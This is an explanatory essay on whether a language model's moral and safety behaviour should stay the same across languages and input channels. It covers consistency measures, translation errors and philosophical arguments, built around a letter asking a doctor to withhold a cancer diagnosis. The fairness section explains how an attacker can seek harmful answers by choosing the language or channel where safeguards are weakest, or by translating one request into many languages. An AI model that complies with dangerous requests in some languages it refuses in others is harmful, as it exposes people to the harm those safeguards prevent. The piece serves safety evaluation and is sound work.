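# Should an AI's Values Be the Same in Every Language and Input Channel?

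## What it means for values to stay the same across languages and input channels

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend or, more ambitiously, as people in general would have reason to want. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this concerns moral and safety behaviour, such as which requests a model declines, what it advises when people's interests conflict, and how frank it is about bad news. A single model serves people in dozens of languages, and many models accept speech, images and video as well as typed text. Researchers call these forms of input modalities, or input channels. A model can respond differently to the same moral question or risky request depending on the language or channel. People disagree about whether that is a defect, and they mean different things by "the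 same values".

### A letter to a doctor

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, in English, for a short, respectful letter asking her father's doctor not to tell him his diagnosis. Her father is 76, and a scan has found pancreatic cancer that has spread. His doctor expects him to live a few months. The hospital told her first, and her father has an appointment on Thursday. He takes bad news hard, and she fears he will stop eating if he learns what he has. Now suppose she sends the same request in Chinese. She doesn't name a country or mention what her father would want in either version.

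The most visible difference would be in the verdict, if the model drafted the letter in one language and declined in the other. But it could draft both letters and still treat her differently. Perhaps only one reply would mention that most cancer patients want to know their diagnosis. One might warn her that the doctor may have a legal duty to answer her father's questions, while the other says only that families usually decide. The model could also give different weight in each language to the father's claim to know and the family's wish to protect him. Hardly anyone would mind if the replies agreed on all of this and differed only in warmth and formality.

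Doctors and ethicists also disagree about such letters. Li, Walker and Nie (2025) explain in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* that in most Western countries a competent patient has a legal right to decide how much to know, whereas in China doctors commonly tell the family first and let relatives control what the patient hears. But attitudes also change over time and differ within a country. In a 1961 study that they cite, 90 percent of American physicians did not routinely tell patients that they had cancer. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, cite a meta-analysis for China in which about 90 percent of patients wanted to know and about half of relatives concealed the diagnosis. They also cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, in which 70.5 percent supported telling patients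 directly but 72.1 percent left the decision to the family in practice.

An instruction to "follow Chinese values" would not settle what the model should write, because Chinese bioethicists draw opposite conclusions from Confucianism. According to *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, some appeal to its idea of interdependence within the family, and others to the high value it places on truthfulness. Doctors' views also vary with the patient's age. In *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors*, 27.2 percent of doctors stressed the family's right to know when the patient was elderly, compared with 9.5 percent for younger adults. Most of the 36 patients, relatives and health workers whom Li, Walker and Nie interviewed thought the family-led approach was better for patients when they took the caregiver's perspective, but preferred to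 be told when they thought of themselves as the patient.

The language also doesn't show where the father is. The daughter may be writing in Chinese from Auckland, where the patients' code gives her father a right to full information. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Models and researchers still fall back on language because it is always available, while richer context is often missing.

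### Invariance and equivariance

Comparing a model's values across languages doesn't require claims about its inner life. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied expressed values, which are "normative considerations stated or demonstrated in model responses", and judged them from what the model wrote rather than from a theory of what it holds inwardly. If the reply to the daughter urges her to find out what her father would want, it expresses something like respect for patients' choices, whether or not it uses the phrase. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) applies the same notion to twenty languages and leaves open how much variation is desirable.

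Now let x be a request, t a change that preserves its meaning, such as translation into Chinese, and f(x) the model's verdict. The verdict is invariant under that change if

f(t(x)) = f(x).

"Draft the letter" is the same decision in any language, so invariance is the right notion for verdicts. It is the wrong one for the letter itself, since it would oblige the model to answer a Chinese request in English. For a written answer the corresponding property is equivariance:

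f(t(x)) = t(f(x)).

Translating a request and then answering it should produce an answer with the same substance as answering it first and then translating the answer, though the wording will differ.

*Don't Trust ChatGPT when Your Question is not in English* (2023) uses this equation to sort tasks. Arithmetic and factual questions are translation-equivariant, because the correct output does not depend on the language. Other tasks are translation-variant, because they depend on things like a word's double meaning or the conventions of a particular language and culture, and translating the input may change what counts as a correct output. Writing a letter to a doctor has elements of both. Chinese and English letters differ in how they open, show deference and close, so a literal translation of a good English letter could be a poor Chinese one. The equals sign therefore has to mean "says the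 same thing in substance", and somebody has to judge whether two outputs do. *Alignment from equivariance II*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the model as the judge. The model answers a question in English, translates the question into German and answers it again, then assesses whether each answer is a reasonable translation of the other. This takes little effort, but a model that misses a moral nuance when it answers may miss it again when it translates and compares.

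A further complication is that a language model usually samples its answer, so the same request can produce different replies. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, therefore define consistency over the whole spread of possible answers. Take the probabilities of the model's replies to x. Then translate x, sample a reply in the other language, translate it back, and take the probabilities of what comes out. The model is consistent if the distance D between the two distributions is small:

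D( answers to x , back-translated answers to t(x) ) ≤ ε.

Because translating twice makes the answers more varied, the definition allows a researcher to sharpen or flatten the round-trip distribution before comparing. This adjustment can hide large differences in yes-or-no verdicts. A model that drafts the daughter's letter 80 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Chinese can pass, since raising the probabilities in the 60/40 split to the power of about 3.4 and rescaling them gives 80/20. For these verdicts, the definition therefore requires only that both languages favor the same answer, which may be enough for a quiz but is arguably too little for a refusal.

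The same scheme covers input channels, since t can stand for reading the request aloud or photographing a handwritten note. But a recording also conveys the daughter's age, accent and perhaps her crying, which the typed text does not. If the model responds more gently to the recording, it may be using this extra information. Invariance is therefore a fair requirement only for the information both versions share.

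### What one could require

The strictest standard requires the model to reach the same verdict on a request in every language and input channel. If it drafts the letter in English, it must also draft it in Chinese. A researcher can test this without knowing the right answer, but this also means that a model that gives the same bad advice in every language passes. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that, on factual questions, a perfectly accurate model is necessarily perfectly consistent, so a gain in consistency may be no more than a gain in accuracy.

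Consistency could instead mean equal error rates. Suppose a model wrongly declines five of a hundred harmless letters in English and five of the same hundred in Chinese. Neither group of speakers is worse served, even if the model declines a different five in each language and so changes its verdict on ten letters. This standard suits safety testing, where a developer wants to know how often a model complies with dangerous requests. However, errors can be counted only when there is agreement on the right answer. Experts largely agree that a model should not explain how to make a nerve agent, but they do not agree on the daughter's letter.

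The remaining option is to require the AI to apply the same principles to whatever context the request reveals. These might include finding out what the patient would want and respecting the law where he is being treated. If the daughter mentions a hospital in Auckland, the AI should bring up the New Zealand code, whether it replies in Chinese or English. If she mentions one in Nanjing, it should describe what doctors there do. The verdict may then vary with the hospital but should not vary with the language. The original case is harder because she gives no location, and much of the dispute is about whether the Chinese language itself counts as context.

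To check for common principles, a researcher has to look at reasons as well as verdicts. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency, which means that a model reaches the same final answer in each language, from trace consistency, which means that the reasoning it writes out is comparable. A model could draft both letters but justify one by the daughter's knowledge of her father's temperament and the other by filial duty. It would reach the same verdict both times, but perhaps not from common principles. The difference would matter in a case where the daughter knows her father wants the truth, because the two reasons could then lead to different answers.

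### Counting changes of verdict

The basic measure is the flip rate, which *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) defines as the proportion of instances in which the output changes across conditions. If a model judges 100 dilemmas in English and in Chinese and its verdict differs on 25, the flip rate is 25 percent. Comparing total approvals would not be enough, because a model could approve of half the dilemmas in each language but not the same half.

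A flip rate means little unless one knows how often the model gives different answers to the same request. Suppose a model answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time in both English and Chinese, so the language makes no difference. If a researcher asks once in each language, the chance of a yes in English and a no in Chinese is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The answers therefore differ 32 percent of the time, just as they would if the researcher asked twice in English. The noise floor is this flip rate for the same request repeated in the same language and channel.

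The obvious remedy is to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate, and it works less well than one would hope. Let the model answer yes 80 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Chinese:

| Comparison | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| English against English | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 32% |
| Chinese against Chinese | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 48% |
| English against Chinese | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 44% |

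The average noise floor is 40 percent, which leaves an excess of four points. If the two shares of yes answers are p and q, the excess is (p − q)², so a twenty-point gap in how often the daughter gets her letter produces an excess of only four points. A researcher who measured the floor only in Chinese would get a negative excess.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *JudgeSense* with models that grade other models' output. They had each model judge every item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. They then subtracted the model's agreement with itself under the same wording from its agreement across wordings. A noisy model can look stable on this measure because its agreement is already low when the wording stays the same. They therefore did not interpret any result where self-agreement fell below 90 percent. That rule would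 exclude the result for the model in the 80/80 example, which agrees with itself 68 percent of the time.

Turning down a model's randomness makes its answers more consistent, but some variation remains. At a setting called temperature 0, a model should always choose its most likely next word, but *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran an identical labelling task at that setting and still saw roughly 3 to 7 percent of the labels change. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced consistency further. On one set of labels, agreement fell from above 0.9 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because every translation is also a rewording, a careful study would compare how often answers change between languages with how often they change between two paraphrases in one language, as well as when the same prompt is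 repeated.

The other remedy is to ask many times in each language and compare the rates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a test score into prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to one question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise. Fifty runs of the daughter's request in each language would give a good estimate of how the model treats that letter, but we would learn little about other families' letters. Unlike averaging, taking a majority vote hides how divided the model is. With five answers per language, the 80/80 model flips only about 11 percent of the time, but the vote also turns an 80 percent yes rate into a 94 percent one.

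### When the translation is at fault

This assumes that t preserves meaning. If the daughter asks the doctor not to tell her father *yet* and the translator drops the last word, the Chinese version asks the doctor never to tell him, and a model that declines only the Chinese request has not changed its values. Published tests contain errors of this size. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a French version of a medical question in which a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts becomes a female patient, and a Slovenian one in which "without resolve" becomes "with decision". Human translators make mistakes too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traced apparent gaps between languages on a human-translated mathematics test partly to errors such as "Thursday" for "Tuesday", and partly to software that misread the models' answers.

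Translation can distort moral dilemmas in subtler ways, because blame depends on small details. Li, Kang and De Bie had a language model translate English posts about family quarrels into colloquial Chinese, adapting them culturally where appropriate. In one English sentence, a sister-in-law lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, she is around sixty and still "lies flat" there, slang for having given up on effort. Two bilingual reviewers found the moral framing intact in a random sample of the translations, and by the usual standards it may well have been. But when the team used Google Translate instead, the average shift in verdicts between the languages fell from 5.6 to 2.6 percentage points. That difference could be chance (p = 0.188), so it is uncertain how much of the shift came from the translator.

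Translation can also hide differences. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same test items in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. On a reading test, scores were 4.7 points lower than in English with the human translation and 1.1 points lower with the machine translation. On a test of logical inference, the gaps were 10.0 and 4.1 points. A plausible reason is that machine translations stay close to the English and are easier for models than what a person would write. People who write to a chatbot in Chinese do not write translated English, so a machine-translated test may make a model look more consistent across languages than its users would find it.

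The practical answer is to use more than one translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared official and machine translations of a 62-item political questionnaire in Spanish and French. Models' average responses to the two versions correlated at about 0.95, and the broad pattern across languages held, but estimates for individual models still depended on the translation.

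### Where people disagree

There are three main positions on what a model should do. The first is that a person should get the same verdict and the same protection whatever language or channel she uses. The second is that a model should let its answers vary with language, because moral norms differ between communities and language is evidence of which community a person belongs to. The third is a compromise in which the model keeps a core fixed, such as refusing to help with serious violence, and lets the rest vary.

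These positions about what ought to happen all depend on matters of fact. The case for variation holds only if language is a decent guide to a person's norms and the variation in models follows those norms. If a model's verdicts shift in Chinese because it has seen less Chinese text or understands it less well, the shift is a fault by anyone's standard. Research on bilingual people is also relevant, because if the same person judges a dilemma differently in her second language, it is unclear which judgement a model should match. The case for uniformity is most pressing if models comply in some languages or channels with dangerous requests they refuse in others. It weakens if training can produce uniformity only by spreading one community's norms or by making the model worse at something else. A fixed core works only if people can agree on what belongs in it and a model can tell core cases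 from the others.

Bui and colleagues found no benchmark for medical questions that separated items that should be the same everywhere, such as how a drug works, from items that may differ, such as screening guidelines. They also found no study of whether consistent or adapted answers leave patients better off.

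## The case for requiring the same values everywhere

Without such studies, advocates of uniform behaviour argue from general principles and from the way people attack and test AI systems. The principles come from decision theory and ethics, and economists and philosophers developed them long before chatbots existed.

### Two descriptions of one choice

Suppose a shopper's income doubles and so does every price. She can still buy exactly what she could before, so she should buy the same things. Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, used this example to explain extensionality, the principle that a choice should depend on the options available and not on how they are described. He called it a fundamental element of rationality, "so elementary that we hardly notice it". Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), called the same principle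 invariance. They thought it was the one assumption, of the four main ones behind the standard theory of choice under risk, that everybody accepted.

People still violate the principle that rewording the same facts shouldn't change a choice. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky gave people statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 survived radiation therapy, but only 22 were alive after five years. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18 percent of people preferred radiation when they read these figures as survival rates, compared with 44 percent when they read them as death rates. According to Arrow, the share of physicians choosing surgery fell from 84 percent with survival rates to 50 percent with death rates. Yet changing "90 live" to "10 die" loses no information, whereas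 most translations lose some.

Such inconsistency can leave people worse off by their own standards. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices between gambles at the same time. Most picked a pair that together gave a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The pair they rejected had the same odds but would win $250 or lose $750, so it was better either way. When the experimenters combined each pair into a single gamble beforehand, everyone chose the better one.

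An adviser can do similar damage. If a model recommends surgery to patients who write in English and radiation to patients with identical scans who write in Chinese, one group is getting the worse treatment. However, the principle covers only descriptions that the chooser would, on reflection, regard as equivalent, and defenders of variation reply that the wording of a request itself carries information.

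### Like cases

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgements are universalizable. In passages that Gale quotes in *Hare's Error*, Hare argues that we contradict ourselves if we judge two situations differently while admitting that they share all their general features. Anyone who wants to treat two people differently therefore has to cite a difference between them. Universal principles can still be specific. "Never kill people except in self-defense" is as universal as "Never kill people", because neither names an individual. So a model can follow one set of principles and still give different advice about a hospital in Auckland and a hospital in Nanjing.

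But Hare's principle doesn't by itself rule out variation by language, because the rule "Draft the letter if the request is in Chinese" names no individual either. Defenders of uniformity also need the premise that the language of a request is irrelevant to what the model is judging. This is plausible in the case of the daughter's letter, since what she should do depends on her father's illness, his wishes and the law where he is being treated, and none of these changes when she switches to Chinese.

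Hare also proposed a test of whether someone sincerely accepts a rule. *Richard Mervyn Hare*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his example of a creditor who wants to jail a debtor but owes money to a third person. The creditor must ask whether he would accept the same rule if it sent him to prison. An English-speaking developer could likewise ask whether she would accept her model's behaviour in Bangla if that were the only language she spoke.

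A related argument concerns reliability. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argued that if people's moral intuitions change with the wording or order of the cases, those intuitions are unreliable and need independent support. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) explains that this is because when someone reaches incompatible verdicts on the same case, at least one must be wrong. In her example, which involves a change of input channel, someone who thinks it wrong to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, should still think so when the story is told in a Scottish accent.

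This reasoning lets a researcher calculate a language model's minimum error rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. If a model's verdict flips between English and Chinese on 25 of 100 dilemmas, then at least 25 of its 200 verdicts (12.5 percent) are wrong. The calculation assumes that each dilemma has a right answer that is the same in both languages.

Demaree-Cotton thinks Sinnott-Armstrong claimed too much. In one study she reviews, 88 percent of people judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger when they read about the stranger first, but only 66 percent did when they read about the friend first. She infers a 22 percent chance that the order determined any given person's answer. Across the significant effects in her survey, about 80 percent of judgements would have stayed the same despite such a change, and she is inclined to call that reliable enough.

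However, her subtraction assumes that nobody moves against the trend. Those two percentages are compatible with anything from 22 to 46 percent of people changing their minds. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that studies of separate groups can't accurately measure these effects, so they tested the same people under different framings. This is easy to do with a model, which can answer the second version without remembering the first. 80 percent may be good enough for one person's intuitions about trolley problems, but a one in five chance that the language determined the daughter's answer would be hard to defend.

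### Weaker protection for some users

Fairness is a more practical reason for uniformity. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) compared models' advice in English and Bangla. On average the Bangla answers were only slightly less safe, scoring 0.690 against 0.728, but one model, DeepSeek 3.2, fell from 0.866 to 0.730. The drop was largest for old discs and for storage systems that spread data over several drives, where the Bangla answers more often omitted warnings about irreversible loss. Respect for Bengali culture doesn't justify these omissions, and the drive's owner has no way of knowing that an English speaker would have got the warning.

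The problem extends beyond repairs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap varies with the type of harm.

Averages are even less reassuring when someone is looking for a harmful answer, because that person can choose the language and channel. Suppose a model responds safely to 99 percent of dangerous requests in typed English, 98 percent in typed Spanish and 80 percent in spoken English. The average is 92.3 percent, or about one failure in thirteen requests. But an attacker who knows the figures will use spoken English and succeed one time in five. Raising the spoken English figure to 98 percent would cut his success rate to one in fifty, while raising the typed English figure to 100 percent would not change it.

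Even 80 percent can slightly overstate the protection, since an attacker can try all three channels. If the model fails on 1, 2 and 20 of the same 100 requests in those channels, he gets 20 harmful answers when the failures overlap completely and 23 when they don't overlap at all. The difference grows with the number of channels. A model that fails on only two requests out of 100 in each of ten languages looks safe and fair, but if it fails on a different two in each language, an attacker with translation software can get answers to 20 of the 100. For dangerous requests, equal error rates are therefore not enough, and a developer should want the model to refuse the same requests everywhere.

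The developer can't just assume which channel is weakest. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 model configurations that were most vulnerable in English. A model that barely writes a language may also comply with an attacker's request in that language and still be of little help. The argument covers only requests where one bad answer can do serious harm. It gives little reason to standardize ordinary advice, since few people try several languages to get the advice they want.

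### What a test in English can show

A model that accepts 20 languages through four input channels can be used in 80 combinations. A thorough test of typed English is informative about all 80 if the model's behaviour carries over between them, but only about typed English if it doesn't. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, concludes that evaluations reporting only English results are incomplete.

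*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on harmful requests in six languages. None of its 75 English responses was unsafe, which makes a true English failure rate above about 4 percent unlikely. Across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of 375 responses were unsafe, or 9.3 percent. The authors warn that their test turned out to measure capability instead of safety, so the gap is weak evidence about how well the model's safety training carries over. Still, an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed the unsafe responses in the other five languages.

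Testing every language separately is expensive, partly because it requires people who can read the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* found that language models are promising as judges of other models' responses but that human oversight remains necessary, especially for subtle harms. Reviewers who read Igala, one of the languages in *LSR*, are harder to find than reviewers who read English. If a model behaved the same way in every language, evaluators would need only spot checks in most of them. They would still need those checks because only tests in other languages can show that the behaviour carries over.

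### Right answers and a shared reality

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, argues on more openly moral grounds. She asked chatbots about values in six languages, and she objects to research that treats their liberal answers as a bias to correct. She says she is not a cultural relativist. In her view, a model that says a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son "is getting the right answer", and people who want a sexist model can train one themselves.

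If she is right about daughters, she is right however many speakers of a language disagree, just as the answer to a sum doesn't depend on how many people accept it. A relativist would deny that there is a right answer apart from what a community accepts. But the speakers of a language are not a community with one view on the matter, since they include the daughters who want to go to university.

Piper also likes the idea of everyone "interacting inside a single shared reality" instead of in a growing number of closed bubbles. She finds that when people on Twitter ask the chatbot Grok whether something is true, the answer usually keeps them in that shared reality. If the answer depended on the language, a Spanish speaker and an English speaker who disagreed could each ask the same model and be told they were right.

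The first of these two arguments applies only to questions that have a right answer we can be fairly confident of. There may be no right answer to whether parents should care more about good manners or independence. The second argument applies to questions like that too, but it also implies that a shared mistake is better than a disagreement in which one side is right. Piper admits that no AI is unbiased and that removing some biases would introduce others. She also wants models to help users make the strongest case for their own views and the strongest case against them. A model could do that in any language without changing its own answer.

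### Wrong in every language

A model can treat like cases alike and still be wrong. Hare thought that universalizability, together with the fact that moral judgements express preferences, leads to utilitarianism. Gale replies that one can treat like cases alike while always giving one party's interests more weight than another's. A model that always sided with the family against the patient would still be treating like cases alike. In 1961, American medical opinion favoured hiding cancer diagnoses from patients, so a chatbot that followed it uniformly would have helped to hide them in every language.

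Defenders can reply that consistency was only ever a necessary condition, and that a uniform mistake is easier to correct because a complaint from one country applies to all the others. Both points seem right, but disagreement between languages is also one of the few signs of error available to a researcher without an answer key. A developer who trains a model to answer consistently may bring the flip rate to zero without removing the errors, and researchers would then lose that sign. It would be better to investigate why the answers differ before training the difference away.

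Equality can also be achieved by making a system worse for the people it serves best. The model with safe-response rates of 99, 98 and 80 percent would be equal if all three were 80. The levelling-down objection is that, if inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though the blind would gain nothing. Some egalitarians answer that blinding them would still make things worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) thinks this answer misses the point, because we should also reject a theory that is wrong about which facts can make an outcome better.

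Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show that in practice many methods for making algorithms fair reach equality partly by making them worse for the group they served better. A cancer screening system can close the gap in detection between men and women by missing more cancers in men, without finding any more in women. The paper compares this to the decision by Jackson, Mississippi, to shut every public pool rather than obey an order to let Black residents in.

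The easiest way to level down a chatbot is to make it refuse. A model that declines every request in every language is perfectly consistent and never helps an attacker, but it is useless. Any sensible requirement therefore has to count over-refusal (declining harmless requests) as well as compliance with harmful ones.

None of this defeats the fairness argument, because the Bangla speaker needs the missing warning, and she gains nothing if English speakers lose theirs. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified temporarily, to force an improvement. A developer could, for instance, withhold a voice feature from everyone until it is safe in every language.

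### When two requests are not the same case

Two requests that look equivalent may also differ in ways that matter. In some of the studies Demaree-Cotton surveyed, one group judged whether it was permissible for "you" to kill one person to save five, and another group judged whether it was permissible for "John". The answers differed by 25 percentage points. She doubts that this change of wording is irrelevant, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about John's. Similarly, a request in Chinese might contain information that the English version leaves out, and a recording of a child's voice certainly contains information that a transcript leaves out.

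The natural reply, which is Hare's, is to ask what the relevant difference is. A researcher can then test the proposed difference by stating it in both versions of the request. Suppose someone says that the model treats the daughter differently in Chinese because the language suggests that her father is in China. Adding "He is in hospital in Auckland" to both requests should then make the verdicts match. If they still differ, a guess about location can't be the whole explanation. Differences between languages also don't necessarily reflect sensitivity to the people who speak them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) concludes that models may show different values in different languages without reliably adapting to the values of each language's speakers.

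### A minimum standard and a limit on gaps

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require that every group get at least a certain rate, rather than that all groups get equal rates. They compared the two approaches on a standard dataset. Enforcing equality steadily lowered the rate of favorable decisions for the advantaged group. Enforcing a rising minimum raised the disadvantaged group's rate until it matched the advantaged group's, after which both rose together. However, for a given degree of equality, enforcing a minimum was usually less accurate than enforcing equality.

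One could combine such a minimum with a limit on gaps. Let s be the safe-response rate in a given language and channel, m the minimum and g the largest acceptable gap. The requirement is then

s ≥ m in every language and channel, and highest s − lowest s ≤ g.

With m at 95 percent and g at 3 points, it sorts some invented models as follows:

| Safe-response rates (%) | Average | Meets the minimum? | Within the gap limit? |
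|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 98, 80 | 92.3 | No | No |
| 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | No | Yes |
| 99, 98, 95 | 97.3 | Yes | No |
| 99, 98, 96 | 97.7 | Yes | Yes |

A gap limit can still reward levelling down. The developer of the model with rates of 99, 98 and 95 could comply by letting the best rate slip from 99 to 98. Mittelstadt and colleagues' rule prevents this by allowing a loss for one group only if it is necessary to improve things for another.

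Limiting the gap between languages and channels is useful even when every rate is above the minimum. The minimum provides most of the protection against attackers, especially if a request counts as safe only when the model handles it safely in every language and channel. The gap limit is for speakers who would still get worse service, and for evaluators. Once evaluators have verified a three-point limit, they can infer from a 99 percent score in English that no other channel is below 96 percent. At rates around 95 percent, a three-point gap reaches two standard errors only with about 420 requests per channel, so 75 would be far too few to verify the limit.

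A developer would need a second minimum and gap limit for harmless requests, to prevent over-refusal. Neither pair would help with the daughter's letter, because it has no agreed answer. In her case, uniformity can require only that if the model treats her differently when she writes in Chinese, someone can point to a relevant difference between the two requests.

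## The case for letting values vary with the language

Defenders of variation answer that the language of a request is often a relevant difference. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should reason "within the linguistic and cultural context of the user". Methods developed for mathematics and code treat reasoning in other languages as a translation of English reasoning. Lee and colleagues think this fails for moral questions, because cultures apply different moral frameworks to them. Their method gives a model a list of 37 moral theories, values and ways of handling conflict. The model picks the ones that suit the situation and the culture, then reasons from them in the user's language. For one situation, it picked reasoning from first principles in English, while in Korean it picked contractarianism, which bases morality on what people would agree to. Lee and colleagues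 connect the Korean choice with Confucian values, which is a little surprising because philosophers usually trace contractarianism to Thomas Hobbes.

Support for this view varies by profession and country. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether an AI should give the same science-based medical answer in every language or adapt it to the medical approaches of the language's culture. About 81 percent of anthropologists preferred adaptation, compared with 46 percent of medical professionals and 39 percent of researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. Among medical professionals, support ranged from 35 percent in Germany to 57 percent in the United States. The survey covered medical answers in general, not particular kinds, and did not include patients.

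### What the choice of words conveys

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that psychologists have applied the principle of invariance using the wrong kind of equivalence. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them, but speakers don't choose at random.

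In one of their experiments, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83 percent of people with the mostly white die said how often black had come up, compared with 36 percent of people with the mostly black die. Listeners respond to such patterns too. In another experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one. When asked for the "half-empty" cup, they were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar inference, in which calling ground beef "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than that.

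A patient who hears that "90 percent survive" may reasonably infer that the doctor thinks well of the treatment. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) asked people about a doctor's choice between saying "80% cured" and "20% remain sick". Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her, and reading arguments for or against invariance made no significant difference. Invariance may therefore be less obvious to most people than Arrow supposed.

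The underlying argument is a short piece of probability. Let C be some background fact, and let "A" and "B" be two wordings. If speakers are more likely to use "A" when C is true, then hearing "A" makes C more likely than hearing "B" would:

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

The same reasoning applies to languages. Suppose that 100 daughters ask for a letter like the one to the doctor, and that 20 of them have fathers in hospital in China. If 90 percent of those 20 and 5 percent of the other 80 write in Chinese, the model receives 22 requests in Chinese, 18 of them about a hospital in China. Seeing Chinese raises the probability that the father is there from 20 to 82 percent. These figures are invented, but a model that ignored the language would discard this kind of evidence.

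However, McKenzie and colleagues point out that even when a wording carries information, the listener should respond differently only if the fact that leads speakers to choose that wording justifies doing so. The language is good evidence that the father is in a hospital in China, which justifies telling the daughter how doctors there usually handle a diagnosis. His being there hardly justifies assuming that he would rather not know, since most patients in China do want to know.

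If a request's language can be evidence about the user, translated tests are harder to interpret. When a researcher translates a request for a test, there is no real user for the language to be evidence about. The model can't tell, so it may change its answer because of an inference that would have been reasonable with a real user.

### One act under two descriptions

In *Against extensionality*, the philosopher Bermúdez (2022) argues for a stronger claim, that framing can rationally affect someone who knows that both descriptions refer to the same outcome and so learns nothing from the wording. His example is Agamemnon, who can free his becalmed fleet only by sacrificing his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He has both preferences even though he knows that following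 Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would be circular and irrational if people ranked outcomes alone, but in his view people rank outcomes as they are described. Each description brings out different reasons, and when a decision is too complex for any single value to settle, a rational person should respond to all of those reasons. The daughter might likewise prefer sparing her father to telling him, and telling him to deceiving him, while knowing that "sparing" and "deceiving" describe the same outcome.

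McKenzie and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the idea that a person's values may not rank every pair of options. The values may be imprecise, as when someone values a hat at between $10 and $20, or they may conflict, as with Sartre's student, who was torn between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. If the student's values don't rank either course above the other, he makes no error if his choice changes with how the options are described. For questions like his, a change of verdict between languages doesn't prove that either verdict is wrong. But McKenzie and colleagues add that it would take much work to show that any particular framing effect reflects the flexible thinking Bermúdez admires.

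Bermúdez's rational person keeps both descriptions in view. His argument therefore better supports a model that raises both protection and honesty in both languages than one that thinks only of protection in Chinese and only of honesty in English.

### Who gets to set the standard

A second argument is political. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, denies that the task is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Building a single moral doctrine into AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and if the technology is powerful enough, this could become a form of domination. On this view, even if Piper is right that daughters deserve higher education as much as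 sons, she still needs a further argument for building her answer into a system that people everywhere use.

Gabriel looks instead for fair ways to choose principles. People might find an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that they all accept for different reasons. They might ask which principles they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Or they might combine their views by voting or another method, although results in social choice theory show that every such method violates some mild-looking condition.

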